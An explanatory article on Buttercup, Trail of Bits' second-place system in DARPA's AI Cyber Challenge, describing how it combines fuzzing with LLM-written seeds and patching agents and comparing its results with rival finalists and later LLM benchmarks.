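# Buttercup: Trail of Bits' automated system for finding and patching software vulnerabilities

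## The contest and the design of Buttercup

Buttercup is a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that finds, proves and patches software vulnerabilities without human help. Trail of Bits, a security research firm in New York, built it for the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a contest that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, ran from 2023 to 2025. Michael Brown, a principal security engineer at the firm, was the lead designer, and Ian Smith was the co-designer. Buttercup won second place and $3 million in August 2025 (Trail of Bits, 2025), and its code is now open source.

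Buttercup searches for vulnerabilities mainly by fuzzing, or running a program on many automatically varied inputs to try to make it fail. Large language models (LLMs), which generate text and code in response to prompts, supply some of the fuzzer's inputs and write the patches.

### Fuzzing in a small example

A hypothetical C library reads name tags. Each tag consists of the letters TAG, one byte giving the length of a name, and the name itself. The library copies the name into a 16-byte buffer without first checking the length.

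To fuzz the library, an engineer writes a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's input to the code under test. Code that the harness never reaches stays untested, and Trail of Bits' *harness-writing* cautions that a poor harness can miss entire subsystems. Random bytes would begin with TAG only about once in 17 million tries, so the engineer also supplies a seed, a starting input such as a correct tag for the name Ann. Seeds go into the corpus, the stored set of inputs that the fuzzer mutates. Buttercup's fuzzer for C code is libFuzzer, part of the LLVM compiler project. It adds a mutated input to the corpus when that input reaches a new path through the code, according to LLVM's manual, *libFuzzer*.

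Eventually a mutation produces a tag with a 20-byte name, and the copy writes four bytes past the end of the buffer. The program may keep running with no sign of the fault. A sanitizer prevents this with checks, built into the program, that visibly stop it when a hidden fault such as an out-of-bounds write occurs. The fuzzer then saves the input that caused the failure. If that input triggers the vulnerability reproducibly, it is a proof of vulnerability (PoV).

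The correct fix is to check the name's length before copying it. A patch that rejects only names of exactly 20 bytes would also stop this PoV, but a 21-byte name would get past it. The contest's organisers wrote their patch rules with such narrow patches in mind.

### The final

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a USENIX Security conference paper, is the main analysis of the contest from outside Trail of Bits. The researchers studied the code of all seven finalists, used the organisers' database of results and logs, and questioned every team. They included members of three rival teams (Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse) and staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the competition. ARPA-H and a gift from Team Atlanta, which won the contest, funded the work. No one from Trail of Bits was an author, although Brown gave the researchers feedback. The scores come from the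 official database, so the rivals' interests matter more for the paper's explanations of who did well and why than for the scores themselves.

Seven of 42 teams advanced from the semifinal. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) lists three companies among them (Trail of Bits, Theori and Lacrosse) and four university-based teams. The scored round lasted about 143 hours, and the organisers withdrew each team's access to its own cloud account at the start. Each system had a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for LLM credit.

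The round had 48 scored challenges, which the organisers built from 24 open-source repositories, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The smallest repository, the image-metadata library libexif, has about 16,000 lines of code, while the network analyser Wireshark has 4.9 million. Together the challenges held 63 known vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The organisers planted nearly all of them. They wrote most by hand, modelled on historical bugs, so that an LLM could not just recall a published flaw from its training data. Competitors could also earn points for previously unknown vulnerabilities in the same code.

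Published counts differ slightly. Trail of Bits (2024) reported 39 teams in the semifinal and later counted 23 repositories in the final, while DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 70 known vulnerabilities. Zhang and colleagues give 42 teams, 24 repositories and 63 vulnerabilities, based on data that Kudu Dynamics kept updating after the event.

Challenges came in two forms:

- **Full challenges (16).** The system received a whole codebase and had to find vulnerabilities anywhere in it, much as a developer might check a new release.
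- **Delta challenges (32).** The system received a codebase and a proposed change to it. Only vulnerabilities that the change introduced or exposed counted, including an old flaw in code that had been unreachable until the change switched it on.

Every scored challenge included harnesses in the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects. A vulnerability counted only if an input to one of these harnesses could cause a crash. This suited a system built around fuzzing, since contestants didn't have to write their own harnesses to score.

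During the round the organisers also sent out 13 SARIF reports, which are static-analysis warnings in a standard format. The systems had to judge which were valid. Eight were, and five were not.

### How the scoring worked

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) contains the full rules. A system could make four kinds of submission.

| Submission | Maximum points | Condition |
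|---|---|---|
| PoV | 2 | The input reproducibly crashes the program through a harness |
| Patch | 6 | The patch removes at least one vulnerability and passes the functional tests |
| SARIF judgement | 1 | The system correctly judges the report valid or invalid |
| Bundle | 7 | Every link between the PoV, patch and SARIF report is correct |

The value of a PoV or patch fell steadily from its maximum at the start of the challenge to half at the deadline. DARPA multiplied the points by

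0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × length of the challenge window).

For SARIF judgements the clock started when the report went out.

A bundle is a submission that links the PoV, patch or SARIF judgement for one vulnerability. Correctly bundling a PoV and patch earned a bonus of half their combined value, and including the right SARIF report added up to 3 points. A wrong link made the bundle's value negative. Zhang and colleagues give the range as −7 to +7, but the guide's formula sets the SARIF part of a faulty bundle to zero, which would limit the loss to 4 points.

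Most vulnerabilities had no SARIF report, so a system could earn at most 12 points from each of them: 2 for the PoV, 6 for the patch and 4 for the bundle. The patch accounted for 9 of the 12, counting its share of the bundle. A system that found every bug but patched none would have earned a sixth of the available points.

DARPA then multiplied each challenge's total by an accuracy multiplier,

1 − (1 − r)^4,

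where r is the number of accurate submissions divided by all accurate and inaccurate ones. At 90% accuracy the loss is a hundredth of one percent. At 50% it is 6% and at 40% it is 13%, the same figures that Zhang and colleagues report. It reaches 32% at 25% accuracy. The formula thus forgave a fair amount of error and came down hard only on systems that submitted mostly wrong answers.

Suppose a system submits a PoV halfway through the window, a working patch three quarters of the way through, and a bundle that links them. The PoV earns 1.5 points, the patch 3.75 and the bundle 2.625, for a total of 7.875. If the system also submitted one patch that failed to build, r would be three quarters and the total would drop only to 7.84, a much smaller loss than the delay caused.

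The accuracy rules shaped the teams' tactics. A second working PoV for the same vulnerability carried no penalty, so teams had reason to submit crashes immediately. An extra patch counted as inaccurate, which gave teams a reason to work out which crashes shared a cause before submitting several patches. Patches that built but failed the functional tests counted as neither accurate nor inaccurate, because developers routinely revise code after a failed test.

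Under the strictest rule, a patch earned points only if it stopped every PoV for that vulnerability, including those from the organisers and all the other teams. In the name-tag example, a rival's 21-byte name would have made the lazy patch fail, even if the patch's maker had never seen such an input.

### The design principle

Brown and Smith split the job into parts and used a suitable technique for each. The team wrote in Trail of Bits' slides, *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), "Don't expect LLMs to do things they aren't good at!"

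Brown gave the reasons in a podcast interview, OpenSSF's *Buttercup's Hybrid Approach* (2026). In Brown's experience, LLMs do badly when shown code and asked for an input that will crash it. They struggle even to produce an input that reaches a chosen point in the program. Fuzzers are good at both but slow, so Buttercup has LLMs write seeds that speed up the fuzzer. No good conventional tool exists for writing patches, so LLMs do the main work there. For both seeds and patches, the team kept the model's task small, supplied plenty of context and used other tools to check the output.

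Zhang and colleagues class the design as "expertise-driven decomposition" and observe that Trail of Bits avoided expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-tier models would be good enough if the problem was divided well. Other finalists made different choices. In its preview of the final, Trail of Bits estimated that Fuzzing Brain got about 90% of its PoVs from direct LLM reasoning and kept fuzzers as a fallback, though it based this on interviews and had not seen the code. The firm did not follow its own principle strictly, since one of Buttercup's LLM tasks looks for vulnerabilities and writes PoVs directly, without waiting for the fuzzer.

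### Four components and one task

Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) divides the system into four components. Orchestration coordinates the others and tracks results. Vulnerability discovery runs the fuzzers, libFuzzer for C and Jazzer for Java, with help from the LLM seed writer. Contextual analysis uses the conventional code-analysis tools tree-sitter and CodeQuery to build the program model, a searchable index of a project's functions and types. Patch generation is a group of LLM agents. Each agent is an LLM with a role, tools and a task, and the system calls it repeatedly until the task is done or abandoned.

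Suppose the name-tag library arrives as a full challenge. Buttercup fetches the code, builds it with and without sanitizers, and starts short fuzzing runs on its harnesses. Meanwhile, an LLM looks up the tag-reading code in the program model and writes seeds that begin with TAG. A 20-byte name triggers the sanitizer, and the discovery component records the input as a PoV. Many similar crashes follow, and the orchestrator groups those with similar stack traces (the lists of function calls active at the crash) so that the patching agents receive one job per group. The agents retrieve the copying function from the program model, write a length check and rebuild the library. They test the patch against the collected PoVs and the functional tests, and revise it if it fails. In the contest, the orchestrator submitted the PoV as soon as it had one, then the finished patch, then a bundle linking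 the two. If it later found that a patch also stopped crashes from another group, it treated both groups as one vulnerability and rebuilt the bundle.

### From the semifinal to the final

In March 2024, DARPA gave Trail of Bits and six other small businesses $1 million each to build an entry. According to Trail of Bits (2024), 19 engineers built the first version of Buttercup in three months and submitted it in mid-July. It already combined fuzzing, LLM-written seeds and cooperating patching agents. The semifinal allowed each system four hours and $100 of LLM queries per challenge.

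Buttercup qualified at the DEF CON security conference that August. Trail of Bits reported that it was the first system to patch six of the bugs and the first to discover three. The public leaderboard showed only the first team to find or patch each bug, so these numbers are of little use for comparing the teams overall.

DARPA changed the contest before the final. In the semifinal, a system could score with a patch only if it had first proved the vulnerability itself, which held back systems that were better at patching vulnerabilities than at finding them. DARPA dropped that condition for the final. It also adopted OSS-Fuzz as a common format, because adapting systems to each repository separately had taken teams a lot of engineering. Budgets grew, and teams could run their own cloud infrastructure and use custom models.

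Trail of Bits concluded from the semifinal that its approach was sound but that Buttercup needed better testing and better handling of Java challenges. The team also thought that seeds aimed at particular types of vulnerability might have helped. It kept the broad design, but the slides describe Buttercup 2.0 as "essentially a from-scratch rebuild". The team wanted more complex analysis, a system it could scale up or down to fit each round's budget, and much greater resistance to errors.

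Three unscored exhibition rounds put the new version to the test in spring 2025. The results below are the firm's own.

The April round had only two delta challenges, with 48 hours for each, according to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup*. Buttercup found and patched a vulnerability in both, and spent about $1,000 of the $30,000 available.

In May, Buttercup processed three of the 18 challenges before a filename-length bug in its vulnerability discovery component halted the system. The bug was unrelated to the quality of the LLMs or the fuzzers, and it occurred even though the team had rebuilt the system partly for robustness. The engineers later reproduced the round and reported success on all 18 challenges. This was good evidence that they had fixed the bug, but weaker evidence of how Buttercup would handle unfamiliar code.

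In the June round, Buttercup found or patched vulnerabilities in 20 of 26 challenges. This figure counts finding and patching together. The scored round was due to open three weeks later, on 26 June.

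## How Buttercup finds vulnerabilities

Buttercup's fuzzers and LLMs share a store of inputs, and either can produce a PoV.

### The fuzzing loop

The loop starts with the sanitizer builds, and the choice of sanitizer determines which faults it can detect. AddressSanitizer stops a program that reads or writes outside its allotted memory. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer catches operations whose result the C standard doesn't define, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large to store.

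Worker programs called fuzzer bots then search for vulnerabilities. According to slides from Trail of Bits, each bot samples one of the active harnesses and runs a short libFuzzer or Jazzer campaign on it. Sampling spreads the machines across many harnesses, of which the final's repositories had 301 in total. Each bot has its own local corpus, and separate merger bots copy its discoveries into a shared corpus, to which the LLMs also add inputs. Buttercup records an input as a PoV if it triggers a sanitizer, a crash or a timeout.

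Zhang and colleagues found no extra fuzzers or dictionaries of format keywords in Buttercup's code. Its team also hadn't collected seeds before the contest, as five other finalists had. Everything Buttercup added to the OSS-Fuzz defaults came from LLMs, except for running many fuzzers in parallel and sharing their corpora.

### The program model

An LLM cannot usefully read a codebase the size of Wireshark in one prompt, so Buttercup has it look up code in the program model. The program model relies on two tools. Tree-sitter parses source files into syntax trees, which mark exactly where each function or type begins and ends, and CodeQuery indexes where the code defines and uses each name.

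The LLM queries the program model through tools, which are ordinary functions. It outputs the name of a tool and an argument, and Buttercup runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt. For the name-tag library, a first query might return the function that the harness calls, a second the copying function inside it, and a third the type definition with the 16-byte buffer. The prompt then contains a few dozen relevant lines. All the input-writing tasks gather context this way before they generate anything, and the patching agents query the same program model.

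The program model describes source code and does not record what happens when the program runs. Theori, Team Atlanta and Shellphish (a team based at Arizona State University) also gave their PoV-writing agents coverage data, run-time logs and a debugger. Zhang and colleagues list only code and guidance on types of weakness as inputs to Buttercup's PoV-writing agents.

### Three jobs for the LLMs

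The first task reads a harness and writes seed inputs for it, so the fuzzers don't have to discover the input format by chance.

The second task tries to increase coverage of a chosen "frontier function", which is a function at the edge of the code that the fuzzers have reached. The LLM only has to work out what an input must contain for execution to get further in.

The third task looks for vulnerabilities directly. The LLM explores the code, forms a hypothesis about a flaw, writes an input to test it and tries again if nothing breaks. Trail of Bits calls this the most expensive of the three tasks because of the exploration and testing. Most rivals with a similar agent first compiled a list of suspected bugs and filtered it. Buttercup instead lets the agent judge what looks suspicious as it works. The agent uses the guidance on weakness types in this task.

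Buttercup passes the third task's results to the fuzzers, including failed attempts, because an input that nearly triggers a bug can be a good seed. Unlike Theori, Team Atlanta and Shellphish, it does not send the fuzzers' findings back to the PoV-writing agent.

In all three tasks, the LLM writes a Python script that generates the input. One reason is that LLMs generate text, while many programs read binary data. *Harnessing Large Language Models for Seed Generation in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship model, refused to generate binary representations at all. Another reason is that many formats contain lengths, checksums or compressed blocks that must be exactly right. Python computes these reliably, but an LLM writing them byte by byte would not. Nearly all the finalists that used LLMs to write seeds also ended up using scripts.

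### An input that mutation rarely reaches

Suppose the name-tag library gains a compressed format. A file now starts with the four bytes ZTAG, and the rest is an ordinary tag compressed with zlib, a common compression library. The program checks the four bytes, decompresses the rest and copies the name into the same 16-byte buffer.

Random bytes would match ZTAG about once in 4.3 billion tries. LibFuzzer uses comparison tracing, which records the values the program compares as it runs and tries copying them into the input, so a mutation soon contains the constant.

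Comparison tracing doesn't help with the compressed part. The values the program compares after decompression generally look different in the file, so copying them in achieves nothing. Changing one compressed byte usually garbles the data that follows. Zlib also stores a checksum of the original data, so the program rejects almost every mutated file before reaching the copy. URL encoding, which replaces some characters with codes such as %2F for a slash, causes a milder form of the same mismatch.

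An LLM that has read the decompression code can write a script of a few lines that builds a tag with a 20-byte name, compresses it and puts ZTAG in front. Mutation fails at the compression step, which the script handles with one call to Python's zlib module.

According to Zhang and colleagues, finalists in the contest found two such vulnerabilities that plain fuzzing missed: one behind zlib compression in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, and one behind URL encoding in Commons Compress, a Java archive library. Two vulnerabilities in the data-transfer tool curl lay behind several cryptographic steps in a row, and no finalist found them. The researchers think LLM errors accumulate over such a chain. A script ensures that the arithmetic is correct, but the LLM still has to work out which calculations the program requires.

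Once the compressed file is in the corpus, the fuzzer can only mutate its compressed bytes, which usually corrupts the file. Team Atlanta, Theori and Shellphish had LLMs write reusable input generators or descriptions of the format's grammar, which let a fuzzer vary the contents and still produce a valid file. To vary the contents, Buttercup has to request another script from the LLM.

### What fuzzing alone could find

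Zhang and colleagues ran plain parallel fuzzing in the laboratory to see which of the final's vulnerabilities ordinary methods could find. They gave each vulnerable harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours, repeated this three times, and counted a vulnerability as found if any run triggered it.

Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 known vulnerabilities, with 30 of 40 in C but only 4 of 23 in Java. The researchers suggest that it did worse in Java because inputs had to satisfy more semantic constraints, the default seeds were worse, and many of the flaws caused timeouts or exhausted memory, which fuzzers handle poorly.

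The C result somewhat overstates how well fuzzing works. The organisers made most of the vulnerabilities in Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks easy to trigger because they wanted to test patching in those projects. The experiment also ran only harnesses known to lead to a vulnerability, information that no contestant had. However, longer runs or better seeds would probably have found more vulnerabilities.

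Six finalists each found between 7 and 16 vulnerabilities that this baseline missed. Together they found 22 of the 29 it missed, and no contestant triggered the other seven. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta challenges, where the proposed change shows roughly where to look. Two teams also had directed fuzzing, a conventional technique that steers a fuzzer towards chosen code, but they found no delta vulnerabilities that teams without it missed. Zhang and colleagues therefore give LLMs most of the credit. The evidence is indirect but fairly strong, since LLM-written inputs were the most common addition to basic fuzzing and few teams improved the fuzzers themselves.

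### Is Buttercup centred on fuzzing?

Trail of Bits describes Buttercup's method as "AI-augmented mutational fuzzing", which fits its architecture. The contest data suggest that the AI contributed substantially to finding vulnerabilities.

Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities. It was one of the six systems that beat the baseline, so plain fuzzing missed at least seven of the vulnerabilities it found. The Java scores are further evidence that LLMs contributed substantially. Buttercup earned 21.3 points for Java PoVs, each worth at most 2 points, so it must have scored with at least 11. Plain fuzzing found only four Java vulnerabilities, so at least seven of Buttercup's were either planted flaws that the baseline missed or flaws that nobody had planted.

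Buttercup's score levelled off after the third of the final's seven phases, but the C projects with easily fuzzed vulnerabilities came in phases three to seven. Buttercup therefore had less chance to find the bugs that suit fuzzers best, so its 28 finds probably understate what its fuzzers could do.

One success came from conventional techniques. The video decoder dav1d contained a signed integer overflow, which UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detects but AddressSanitizer does not. Several teams had included the right sanitizer, but only Buttercup handled the vulnerability correctly. The baseline fuzzer also found it, so Buttercup's advantage over its rivals was careful handling of builds and sanitizers.

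It is unknown how many of the 28 vulnerabilities came from the fuzzers and how many from the third LLM task. Nobody has published an ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time and measures the difference. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSS-CRS* that the competition scored whole systems and gave no way to attribute results to individual techniques. Even complete logs might not show which component deserves credit, because a fuzzer may reach a crash by mutating an LLM's failed attempt.

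42-b3yond-6ug, a rival team based at Northwestern University, earned 21.1 points for Java PoVs, almost the same as Buttercup. It used LLMs to write seeds but had no agent that wrote PoVs directly. Seeds and fuzzing can therefore get well past the Java baseline without a direct search, although 42-b3yond-6ug also had directed fuzzing and seeds collected in advance. So Buttercup's Java results don't prove that its third task found much.

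The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) lists Buttercup's seed generator as a separate component in its catalogue for OSS-CRS, a framework for running parts of the contest systems on other projects. Researchers could now test the generator properly by running it with and without the fuzzers, and with the third task switched off.

### How the other finalists searched

Theori's system started from LLM reasoning. The static analyser Infer and LLMs produced bug candidates (thousands, according to Trail of Bits), which an LLM ranked by confidence. One agent then tried to make execution reach the suspect code, and another tried to trigger the flaw. Fuzzing Brain also relied mainly on LLMs. It ran many agents in parallel, and its fuzzers did not share their corpora.

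Team Atlanta combined as many methods as it could and was the only finalist to use concolic, or part-symbolic, fuzzing. A concolic fuzzer runs the program on a real input and records each branch condition as a formula over the input's bytes. A solver then looks for bytes that would make the program take the other branch. This method would get past the ZTAG check immediately, but compression tends to produce formulas too large to solve.

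The PoV points that Zhang and colleagues report for these teams are below.

| Team | Main approach to discovery | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many fuzzing and LLM methods together | 52.6 | 27.0 | 79.6 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | Fuzzing with LLM-written seeds | 49.1 | 21.1 | 70.1 |
| Theori | LLM agents working from bug candidates | 22.7 | 31.6 | 54.3 |
| Trail of Bits | Fuzzing with LLM seeds, plus direct LLM search | 31.0 | 21.3 | 52.4 |
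| Fuzzing Brain | Direct LLM search, with fuzzing in parallel | 22.6 | 29.7 | 52.3 |

Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain finished within two points of each other despite using different methods. The two LLM-first teams did best in Java, where plain fuzzing was weakest, and the teams that focused most on fuzzing did best in C. However, system failures distort the totals, and Theori's system also stalled partway through the round. The table is therefore stronger evidence that several approaches worked than that any one of them was best.

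### Brown's claim and the newer models

Buttercup's design is based on Brown's view that LLMs "aren't great" at finding crashing inputs just by looking at code. The OpenSSF podcast with that remark came out in February 2026 but was probably recorded around September 2025, because Brown describes Buttercup's release as about a month old. The success of the LLM-first finalists was already evidence against a strong version of the claim, and results from 2026 are much stronger evidence against it.

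The closest test is *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026). Its lead author and a co-author belonged to the Fuzzing Brain team, which had relied heavily on LLMs in the contest. Each model received a project's source code and a harness, and could submit inputs and see what happened, but could not fuzz the program used for grading. Claude Opus 4.8 produced a crash in 60 of 77 challenges, and all three models tested failed on 13. The test was easier than finding one particular vulnerability, because any reproducible crash outside the harness counted, including excessive memory use. It still required the models to do what Brown said they did badly.

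OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results* compares an LLM agent with a fuzzer on 304 vulnerabilities. The fuzzer found 80. Claude Code, a general coding agent, running Opus 4.6 with basic instructions, found 244, including 74 of the fuzzer's 80. The choice of model matters a great deal. On 51 vulnerabilities from the AIxCC final, Opus 4.6 found 47 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 found 23.

These numbers don't show that a bare agent would have beaten Buttercup in the contest. The agent had three trials per task, with up to eight hours and $30 of LLM credit for each, and didn't have to keep a large system running unattended for six days. The benchmark also draws on AIxCC problems and Team Atlanta's internal tests, according to the conference talk *OSS-CRS* (Chin, 2026). Newer models may have seen some of the contest's answers in training. Anthropic had the same worry when Opus 4.6 reproduced many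 old Firefox vulnerabilities, so it asked the model to look for new ones.

Previously unknown bugs avoid that problem. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, including projects that others had fuzzed for years. The model could use fuzzers and debuggers. In two of the three cases the researchers describe, it found the bug by reading past fixes or searching for risky function calls after fuzzing failed. The third bug involved a compression algorithm, and even tests that covered every line and branch could still have missed it. Anthropic later reported that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

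Brown's claim was a reasonable basis for a system designed around the models of 2024 and 2025, but it no longer holds for the best models, at least when they can run the program and see the result. The case for combining LLMs with fuzzers has held up better. In OpenSSF's *CRSBench*, a system that ran an LLM agent and a fuzzer with a shared corpus found 12 of the 54 vulnerabilities that both had missed when run alone. Some of that gain may come from extra attempts, since the agent succeeded in only 63% of trials. The fuzzer alone still found six vulnerabilities that the agent missed. It spent nothing on LLMs, while the agent cost about $17 per trial.

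## How Buttercup writes and checks patches

Once Buttercup has a PoV, its patcher has to remove the fault without breaking anything else. Brown told OpenSSF that the patcher was the project's biggest success and worked much more often than Brown had expected. Brown added that open-source targets made patching easier because the models had been trained on that code. Buttercup could therefore do worse on private code.

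### One crash, step by step

In the name-tag library, a 20-byte name has overflowed a 16-byte buffer. The patcher starts from the sanitizer's report and the stack trace. Some rivals also gave their patching agents the PoV's bytes or debugger output, but Zhang and colleagues list neither for Buttercup. Buttercup's agents look up source code in the program model and reason from that code.

The agent starts with root-cause analysis. The crash happens in the copying function, but the cause is a missing comparison between the length byte and the buffer's size. The agent can use up to 15 PoVs for the same fault, which makes it less likely to mistake a detail of one input for the cause.

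An agent then chooses a fix, such as rejecting long names, cutting them to 16 bytes or enlarging the buffer. Enlarging the buffer to 20 bytes would stop this PoV but leave the fault in place.

Once an agent has written the patch, Buttercup builds the patched library, replays the PoVs and runs the project's tests. DARPA did not promise a standard way to run those tests, and it reserved the right to add tests of its own. A patch could therefore pass all of Buttercup's checks and still fail in the contest.

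If a check fails, a reflection agent reads the error and advises on the next attempt. For example, an unknown type in the build log may mean the writer needs more code from the program model. A PoV that still crashes the library may mean the root-cause analysis was wrong. The loop continues until a patch passes or Buttercup abandons the job.

### How an agent edits code

The contest required each patch as a unified diff, a format that marks added and removed lines and gives their line numbers. Buttercup's LLM doesn't write one. Slides from Trail of Bits show that the prompt contains named snippets of code, each with its file path and line numbers. The LLM returns the name and path with the old code and its replacement. For the name-tag library, the answer might contain:

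| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | `copy_name` |
| File path | `tag.c` |
| Old code | `memcpy(buf, name, len);` |
| New code | `if (len > sizeof(buf)) return -1; memcpy(buf, name, len);` |

Ordinary code can then find the old text, swap in the new text and compute the diff. The LLM doesn't have to count lines, which LLMs often get wrong. A quick check that the old text matches the file can also catch a bad edit before a slow build begins.

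The LLM still needs the right snippets. A summary published with Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes an earlier test on the web server nginx. Adding two type definitions from elsewhere in the code to the prompt raised the number of patches that compiled from 5 of 20 to 18 of 20.

### Three, four or seven agents

When Trail of Bits released the code, it wrote that "seven distinct AI agents" produce the patches. The firm's slides describe three job titles: software engineer, security engineer and quality engineer. Zhang and colleagues' table of techniques lists four roles: root-cause analysis, strategy, patch creation and reflection. Their text lists context retrieval instead of strategy.

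Zhang and colleagues give five roles across two lists. Trail of Bits doesn't name the seven agents in its release post, but it probably counted supporting tasks that the researchers included in larger roles. The firm and the researchers agree on what the patcher does.

Ordinary code mostly sets the order of the steps and what passes from one agent to the next. The slides say this gave the team more control. LLMs choose the next step mainly when something has gone wrong. The patcher is fewer than 6,000 lines of Python, and its preferred model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model.

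A fixed order keeps the agents on task. But a mistaken diagnosis passes directly to the agents that choose and write the fix, so they may patch the wrong problem. The reflection agent can correct this only if a build, a PoV or a test fails.

### Why it replays up to 15 PoVs

Buttercup had no access to the rival teams' proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) that its patches had to stop. Instead, it tested patches against crashes from its own fuzzers, which often produced many crashes from the same bug. For example, if names of 20, 21 and 200 bytes all trigger one bug, testing with all three exposes a patch that blocks only one length.

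Buttercup replays up to 15 variants for each sanitizer, both while it drafts a patch and before it submits one. Each sanitizer needs its own build and detects different symptoms, so a patch may stop one sanitizer from reporting an underlying fault while another still reports it.

The limit of 15 variants saves time. Lacrosse's system generated more than 1,200 PoVs for a single vulnerability before it ran out of resources and crashed. Builds were also slow. One Wireshark challenge took 492 seconds to build, and Buttercup, unlike Team Atlanta and Shellphish, did not cache builds between attempts. The drawback is that a sixteenth variant might reach the fault by a path that the others missed.

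### No patch without a PoV

Although the final's rules allowed it, Buttercup never submitted a patch for a vulnerability it hadn't triggered, according to Trail of Bits. Without a PoV, Buttercup has no input to replay, so it cannot test whether a patch fixes the vulnerability. An incorrect patch would also lower the accuracy multiplier. Buttercup therefore gave up possible points on flaws that are easy to spot in the code but hard to trigger.

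Theori took the opposite risk by submitting speculative patches, meaning patches without a PoV. Trail of Bits estimated from an interview that Theori's system would submit up to two of these for each patch backed by a PoV. Zhang and colleagues, who read the code, report that the system held speculative patches back for at least 45 minutes, and that their submission also depended on how well its PoV-backed patches had done.

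Theori ended with about 20 correct patches out of 63 counted, and Buttercup with 19 out of 24. Speculation may not explain most of the gap in wrong patches, because Theori's came in bursts on one or two challenges. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Theori's agents worked in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

### Grouping crashes and building bundles

Buttercup discards crashes whose stack traces it has already seen, then groups the rest by stack trace. But the same fault can produce different traces. Suppose the name-tag library reads tags from files and from a network connection, and both routes call the faulty copying function. The two traces differ, so Buttercup starts with two groups. A length check inside the copying function stops the crashes in both groups. This is good evidence that they share a cause, so Buttercup merges the groups and needs only one patch.

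Buttercup repeats this calculation over all its PoVs whenever a new one arrives, and immediately submits any new patch it needs. Shellphish waited at least an hour before submitting, which gave it more crashes to compare but lost it points for speed. Buttercup kept more of each patch's value by submitting quickly, but a later crash might show that two patches it had already submitted fixed the same fault.

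Buttercup bundled the patch that stopped a group's crashes with a PoV from that group. DARPA let teams change or delete bundles until the deadline without losing points for lateness, so Buttercup could rebuild them whenever groups merged. It added a SARIF report to a bundle only when the report matched one of its PoVs.

In the proxy program shadowsocks, some grouping methods mistook five separate buffer overflows for one. All five were in one large function that parses JSON, a common text format for data. Their crashes differed only in the line number, so methods that compared function names or the general similarity of traces couldn't tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues do not say which teams made this mistake. Buttercup also compares traces by similarity, but that doesn't prove it made the mistake, especially since its scoring stopped partway through the final.

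A patch can make up for bad grouping in some cases. Three systems fixed shadowsocks overflows for which they had no PoV, even though two of them wrote patches only in response to PoVs. Their LLMs had corrected the same error everywhere it appeared in the function. Replaying several PoVs also helps, because a patch for one overflow won't stop a crash from another in the same group.

### What the patcher achieved

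Of Buttercup's 24 counted patches, 19 (79.2%) were correct. Among teams with more than 20 counted patches, only Team Atlanta was more accurate, at 83.8%. Trail of Bits reports an accuracy of more than 90%, which matches Buttercup's rate for PoVs (28 of 31 correct).

All 19 of Buttercup's bundles were correct. Eighteen linked a PoV with a patch, and one also included a SARIF report. Across all seven teams, 91 of 99 bundles were correct, and seven of the eight failures came from a bad patch, so matching a patch to its PoV was fairly easy once the patch worked.

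Trail of Bits was also proud of a patch of more than 300 lines, the largest that any team submitted, and took it as a sign that Buttercup understood complex code. Length is weak evidence of that, and the firm does not say in its post that the patch scored. Buttercup did score with a one-line change, and one line is the ideal fix for many faults, such as a missing null check.

To see how hard the patching was, Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval (a basic patching agent from Team Atlanta's system). Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was available during the contest, and received the PoVs and sanitizer reports for all 63 known vulnerabilities. Claude Code's patches passed every automatic check in 53 cases, but two experts judged 20 of them (38%) semantically wrong, meaning that they stopped the crash without properly repairing the program. MultiRetrieval's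 patches passed in 57 cases, and the experts judged 26 of them (46%) semantically wrong.

Buttercup's error rate of 21% is much lower than the laboratory agents' rate, but the samples and the marking differed. Buttercup patched only vulnerabilities that it had found itself, mostly in the first three of seven phases, while the laboratory agents faced the full set. The contest relied mainly on builds, tests and PoVs, so some patches that the experts rejected might have scored in the contest.

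Another difference is that the laboratory agents' percentages seem to count vulnerabilities rather than individual patches, so a single patch was probably wrong more often than they suggest. Subtracting the wrong cases leaves 33 for Claude Code and 31 (57 minus 26) for MultiRetrieval, which are exactly the numbers of vulnerabilities that each fixed in at least one of three runs.

### A patch that passes every test

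Suppose each name tag ends with the position of the next tag in the file. In a malicious file, one tag ends with its own position, so the library reads that tag forever. An LLM adds a counter that ends the loop after 1,000 tags.

The patched library builds, and the PoV now finishes instantly. The project's tests also pass, because their longest file has 50 tags. But a conference with 1,500 guests loses the last 500 name tags with no error message. The malicious file also still makes the library read one tag 1,000 times. A proper patch would reject a tag that points back to one the library has already read.

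More PoVs would not reveal the mistake, because the counter stops all 15 variants and would stop every rival's PoVs too. To find it, someone has to test a long but legitimate file or read the patch and object to it.

Zhang and colleagues found that hard-coded limits like this were a common error when the laboratory agents patched infinite loops. Four of the seven Java vulnerabilities that neither the contestants nor those agents could patch were infinite loops. Patchers like Buttercup's depend on information about a bug's cause, and a timeout provides much less of it than a buffer overflow does.

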